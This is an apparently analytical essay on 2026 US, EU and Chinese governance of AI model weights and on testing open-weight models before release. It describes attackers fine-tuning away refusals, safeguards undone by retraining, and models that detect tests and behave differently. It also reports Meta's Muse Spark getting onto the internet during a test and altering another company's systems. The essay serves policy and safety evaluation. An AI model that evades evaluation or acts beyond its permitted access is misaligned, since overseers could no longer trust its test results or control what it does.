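On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement completely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as basing the decision on BIS's view of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026) adds that Lutnick described two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Customers began to regain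 access on 1 July.

No court ruled on the controls. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a software company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June. Its main claim was that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Commerce therefore lifted the controls without conceding that it lacked the power to impose them.

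### Whether a letter could stop a posting

Commerce is not publicly known to have sent a letter requiring an export licence to a developer about to post weights, so what would happen can only be inferred from the existing rules. Suppose a US developer announces on Monday that it will post a model's weights on Friday, and on Wednesday BIS sends it a letter requiring a licence for any export of them.

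The letter would probably be valid for private transfers. On Wednesday the weights are unpublished and subject to the EAR, so the developer would need a licence to send an advance copy to a hosting company in Singapore.

The public posting of model weights is hard to stop under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has told exporters that technology "made public by the transaction in question" is not subject to them. On that reading, a public upload falls outside BIS's authority, even though the same file was within it before. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides for interim controls under the EAR, so those controls seem to have the same limit.

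In response, BIS could withdraw that advice, which it gave in answer to a question about an academic paper. It could then argue that weights stay controlled until the public has them, and that uploading them gives every military intelligence service a copy at once. It could also amend the definition of "published" to exclude named weights, as it did for gun files. This might take only days, since BIS doesn't have to invite comments first. Any of these steps would raise the free-speech problems of a licence to publish, because the letter would then be aimed at publication itself.

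In practice the developer would probably wait. A wilful violation of the EAR can bring up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would risk that on their lawyers' reading of a BIS answer from 2016. The developer could sue, but Legion's case shows that the government can end a lawsuit by withdrawing the order once it has what it wanted.

### The July dispute over Chinese models

Moonshot published Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable 5 came back. AKE Group reports that evaluators placed Kimi K3 third on several combined benchmarks, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that its release reopened the question of whether to restrict open weights as the United States already restricts chips.

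American developers also had a commercial complaint against Chinese companies, which they accused of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. They wanted Washington to regulate it, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that some officials suggested retaliating with export controls and other limits on Chinese open models.

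Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against this. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and publishes open models, so it had much to lose from a ban. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) notes that an industry letter of 27 July defended open-weight models without mentioning China. CNAS described Washington as still weighing restrictions in mid-August.

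Export control is a poor tool for stopping Americans from downloading Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because those downloads are imports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a Chinese developer on its Entity List, but that restricts exports to the developer, not downloads of its models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after BIS listed it in January 2025.

To keep Americans from using Chinese weights, the government would need the power to restrict foreign technology entering the country. The Commerce Department has such a power and used it in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar ban on Chinese models could bind American cloud companies and other businesses. The ban would be expensive for them because Chinese open models are widely used. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that these models handled about 61 percent of the traffic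 among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The ban would not affect the hackers in Moscow in the earlier example, who can download the model from a server outside the United States.

### The August framework and its exemption

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine advanced models before release. The order said the relevant section did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to what the order itself creates, so it did not prevent Lutnick's letter ten days later, which relied on older powers. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed statutory authority, existing or new, to impose mandatory licensing lawfully.

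Officials previewed the framework to AI companies on 4 August. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that open-weight models were exempt but officials were considering whether to include them. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner, so developers of open weights cannot check how far the exemption goes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

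The government already has considerable influence over the release of closed models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* presents these events and the letter to Anthropic as de facto licensing. It describes one launch that officials delayed and two models that they forced off the market, but no release that they refused outright.

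MacCarthy thinks the exemption makes little sense. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet through a tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. The exemption would let it do so without the review that applies to closed models, even though nobody could switch version 1.2 off afterwards.

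Supporters of the exemption often argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. This is true, but it understates the difference, because the developer of a closed model can notice the attempt and close the account. A better answer is that a review can measure what a model does without its safeguards, which matters more for open models than for closed ones.

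MacCarthy also argues that a ban on a dangerous open model could be enforced. Most users download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and US law can reach both. A ban would probably keep the model away from ordinary businesses. It would be less effective against a criminal who needs only one copy, so he relies on cooperation with China for those cases.

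### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could remove the doubt about legal authority, and by early December 2026 its members had put forward three major proposals. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which dates from July.

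All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare the proposals' main powers.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
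| Before release | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to stop a release | The regulator withholds approval | The Commerce Secretary blocks it | The government blocks a dangerous model |

If the government does nothing, a developer has to wait under the MONITOR Act but may go ahead under the FRONTIER Act, if that Act works as the comparison suggests. The MONITOR Act is therefore the closest to the licensing systems that courts have distrusted, and it would need firm deadlines most. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's present approach, but that approach exempts open weights, so the Act would go further unless it exempted them too.

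The SAFE AI Act covers more than release. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which would also protect against theft. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Developers would be liable when their models did unintended things that harmed outsiders.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, routine testing would begin in September 2028. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about three to seven months. If that gap continued, by September 2028 anyone could download models as good as the best closed ones of early 2028, none of which would have gone through the new tests.

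### Whether the bills would end open-weight releases

A law can end open-weight releases without mentioning them if it requires something that only a closed developer can do. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model are equally good at hacking, and both refuse to help attackers. The closed developer can show the regulator that it monitors accounts and repairs safeguards when they fail. The open developer can't, because users run the model on their own machines, where they can train the refusals away. A regulator that judges each model by what a determined user could do with it will approve only the closed one.

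Halting orders have a similar problem because they don't affect copies that other people hold. A law that requires developers to be able to obey such an order therefore rules out publishing the weights of any model it covers. A separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to have a guaranteed way to shut a model down. Lieu's office presents it as a response to the events of June, when Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

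Liability could deter a developer from publishing weights even after it had permission. Unlike a company that sells access, a developer that gives weights away cannot know even roughly who its users are or raise its prices to cover the risk. A downloader may also have retrained the model before it caused any harm. Insurers might therefore refuse to cover a small developer.

Sponsors can reply that the bills target dangerous models, whether open or closed. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Most of the open models that businesses use for translation or customer service would not come near that threshold. For the few that do, keeping the weights closed may be what the law should achieve.

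Careful drafting could address some of the other objections. When critics said that California's SB 1047 would end open-source AI, its author, Scott Wiener, narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. He also shifted responsibility for a fine-tuned model to whoever spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Federal sponsors could adopt both changes. The Center for American Progress proposes giving developers of open and closed models access to the courts whenever the government restricts a release.

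The proposals would probably leave most open-weight releases alone and stop some of the strongest. The difficult cases in between are models somewhat better than any that people can already download. A regulator that compared each model with the best available weights would approve more of these than one that applied a fixed limit. This comparison would also make the American standard depend on what foreign developers publish.

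### What the EU and China require before release

The EU's AI Act does not require permission to release a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in ECCN 4E091. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, try to make the model misbehave, keep it secure and report serious incidents. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. These duties apply to anyone who places such a model on the European market, including a developer in California who offers weights for download there.

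Open developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk. ECCN 4E091 took nearly the opposite approach, controlling the largest models unless they were open. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order might at most get the files removed from major platforms, so the duties that apply before release matter much more than they do for closed models.

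China requires more than the EU before a launch, but its main rules cover services rather than the release of weights. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that more than 700 models had done this by the end of 2025, and they use the figure to argue that review before launch can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The rules exempt developers who do not serve the public in China, so posting weights on a foreign website apparently needs no filing. The assessment also focuses on content, including political content, so a model that passes may still be dangerous if a hacker uses it.

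The Chinese government has begun to consider restricting the export of open weights. In July 2026, its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the options included barring public release. In October, CNAS described new draft export controls as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. The Jamestown Foundation expects tiered governance, which would presumably let weaker models stay open while the government held back the strongest.

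Chinese developers have so far continued to release open weights, despite what Webster described in August as speculation since January 2025 about a crackdown. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open model in early December. If Beijing begins to hold back the best models, American developers of open weights may find their own regulators harder to satisfy, because a model that adds little to what anyone can download today would add much more if the best public Chinese weights stopped improving.

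## Testing a model before its weights are released

A regulator needs test results to know how much a new open-weight model adds to what anyone can already download. In the United States, the developer mostly decides what to test, because the government's voluntary review reportedly exempts American companies' open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The tests have to come before release, while the developer can still act on the results.

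### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, but every existing copy would keep working.

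The developer can also no longer monitor users, ban abusers, filter answers or repair safeguards. Only the safeguards trained into the weights remain, and people have already made thousands of versions of open models without those safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a release can weaken other systems too, because attackers may be able to study an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones.

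Testing only the version the developer releases can be badly misleading. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and gave the model more training in biology, it scored above the company's estimate for human experts.

### From a list of harms to a decision

A careful developer would go through six steps.

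1. Define the harms of concern, and who might cause them. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai distinguish four groups in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's own. The last two groups matter even if they are small, because they can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.
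2. Run the same tests on the best models that are already public.
3. Adapt a copy of the model towards each harm, as an attacker would, and test that copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats this as necessary for any worst-case assessment of open weights.
4. Have outsiders check the work. They need access to the weights, since a chat window does not show what somebody could do by changing them.
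5. Compare the results with a threshold fixed before the tests began. Concordia AI and Z.ai would set it lower than for a closed model, whose developer can still intervene after release.
6. Choose full release, staged access or withholding. Full release requires that the risk be acceptable both for the model itself and for the versions others are likely to make from it.

The developer should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use. A threshold chosen after the scores are known is a weak safeguard, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to set the threshold just above those scores.

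Few developers have published evidence of doing all this. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing a deliberately adapted version before release.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes that test. It assumes an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

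The researchers rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, with little loss of general ability. They also trained separate versions for biology, using web browsing and expert data, and for hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

OpenAI tested whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to the capability level the company calls "High". In biology, a model at this level gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the model's scores with those of human experts, most of whom had doctorates and laboratory experience.

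| Biology test | Expert score | Adapted gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

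The adapted model contained a great deal of knowledge but was worse than experts at diagnosing failed experiments. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the adapted model did about as well as o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

Adaptation added little to the model's hacking ability. The original had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The adapted version scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker might manage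 that on a private copy of some software, but would be unlikely to do so unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the adapted model did not reach High in either field. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and it published the weights.

Outside reviewers influenced OpenAI's testing method, but they could only advise, and OpenAI made the final decision about its own product. SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. One result was the test on unpublished protocols. OpenAI rejected advice to drop the published-protocol test from its criteria because that would have left a gap.

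Wallace and colleagues did not adapt the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond what those models could already do. Other limitations could have led them to understate it. The attacks used little training data, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. An attacker might also have gained more by restoring the biology text that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

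### Removing hazardous text from training data

OpenAI removed some hazardous biology text and roughly halved several other biology datasets before training gpt-oss. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two did about equally well in biology.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result from a more systematic experiment. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. The strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict filter used a small AI classifier to restore harmless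 documents in the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

The researchers then measured knowledge related to biological weapons with a public multiple-choice test that contains nothing dangerous itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version that did not show the model the choices together.

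For comparison, the researchers protected some models after training with "circuit breaking", which scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful subject. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well, and neither did much damage to general knowledge. When the researchers retrained the models on biology text, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the models protected only after training. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

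O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model still answered well when they gave it a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence failed when they both retrained the model and supplied passages. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost an attacker roughly $100 at $3 an hour per chip. Good data is probably a bigger obstacle, since the public test and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce.

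The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, which did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the test. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Casper and colleagues add that it may be hard to filter out hacking skills without also losing defensive ones. Filtering may therefore help least with hacking, the ability that caused most of the disputes over open models in 2026.

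### Stronger safeguards in 2026

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered data and periodically trained it in the opposite direction on the unwanted subject, making it worse at predicting such text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. Larger models had a better trade-off between resistance and lost general ability.

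It is unknown whether this would work on Kimi K3, which is thousands of times larger. Encouragingly, filtering suppressed the unwanted subject more in larger language models, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites that result but leaves open whether it holds for biological models such as Evo 2. Filtering whole documents also discards useful material, because a harmless document may contain a few unwanted words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens instead.

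*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that leaving harmful text out of the training data does not guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn the content, and questions whether the omission fully explains the *Deep Ignorance* results. A developer should therefore test the finished model's resistance by trying to retrain it, rather than infer that resistance from the training data.

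Safeguards added after training have a worse record. Designers often report that their safeguards withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best have lasted only several hundred retraining steps when other researchers attacked them. With enough data and training, an attacker can undo any safeguard. A durable one makes misuse more expensive, which may stop a hobbyist but probably not a government.

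### What governments found in Kimi K3

The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 while its weights were still unreleased. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June, scored 24 percent, and the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

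The institutes also asked K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulation had no active defenders, so the institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access.

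This information was useful before a release, but it came from a partial test. Moonshot's hosting arrangements allowed the institutes to run only some of their evaluations, and the institutes did not report testing a version adapted for hacking. AISI planned a fuller test once the weights were public, which could help defenders prepare but would come too late to influence Moonshot's decision to release them.

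### Releasing in stages

Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then gave other users access through its servers, and released the weights last. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* said this was the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 open-source projects.

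*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Restricting access until a fixed date gives defenders some notice, but it works as a test only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights after a bad result.

A developer can learn more by letting customers retrain the model on the developer's servers, where it can see what they try to make and still stop them. It can also give users part of the model and keep the rest on its servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A third option is to release the model in encrypted form, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

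### How test results mislead

A test measures what a model can do with the tools available at the time. Most of the biology improvement in adapted gpt-oss came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, not from new knowledge in the weights. Better search tools, or software that lets several copies of a model divide up a task, could later improve the performance of any model already public. A developer can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

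Evaluators can also miss abilities that a model already has. In its study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, AISI said it had probably slightly underestimated open models because it had not tried to get the best performance out of them. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Results also depend on the test used. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability, while AISI placed it five months behind on short hacking tasks.

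When a model's risk is judged against that of other open models, competitors' releases can move the threshold. When OpenAI began testing gpt-oss, it mainly compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the adapted gpt-oss generally did better in SecureBio's tests. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the adapted gpt-oss, which would therefore have looked more dangerous a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk too, because marginal comparisons miss the build-up of small advances.

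### One release decision

Suppose a developer has a model with Kimi K3's hacking scores. Before testing, the developer set score limits for an adapted version of the model. The limits at which it would withhold the weights are close to the best closed models' scores. The other limits and the adapted version's scores are invented.

| Test | As shipped | Adapted | Staged access at | Withhold at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
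| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Flaws used to run chosen code, out of 41 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

The shipped version is below every limit, so a developer that tested only that version would publish the weights. The adapted version completes four network attacks, which is enough to require staged access.

Ten attempts are too few for a close decision. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent will succeed at most once in about 15 percent of such tests. With 40 attempts, the chance of four or fewer successes falls to about 0.3 percent. AISI estimated that a run of this kind cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so 30 more would cost about $1,400, which is trivial compared with the cost of training the model.

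The developer now gives security companies access through its own servers and lets outside reviewers work on the weights at a secure site. If the reviewers produce a version that completes seven out of ten attacks, the developer has to withhold the weights. If they can't produce one that completes more than four, the developer can publish them once the security companies have fixed the flaws they found and most users have installed the fixes.

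A rival might publish its own weights in the meantime. By the reasoning behind the cost-benefit formula, withholding a model achieves little once an equally capable one is public. The developer could therefore add an exception to its rule that allows release if a public model does at least as well after the same adaptation. If the rival's model completes five attacks, the developer could release a model that completes four, but not one that completes seven. To use the exception, the developer would have to adapt the rival's weights itself, which OpenAI did not do with the models it compared with gpt-oss.
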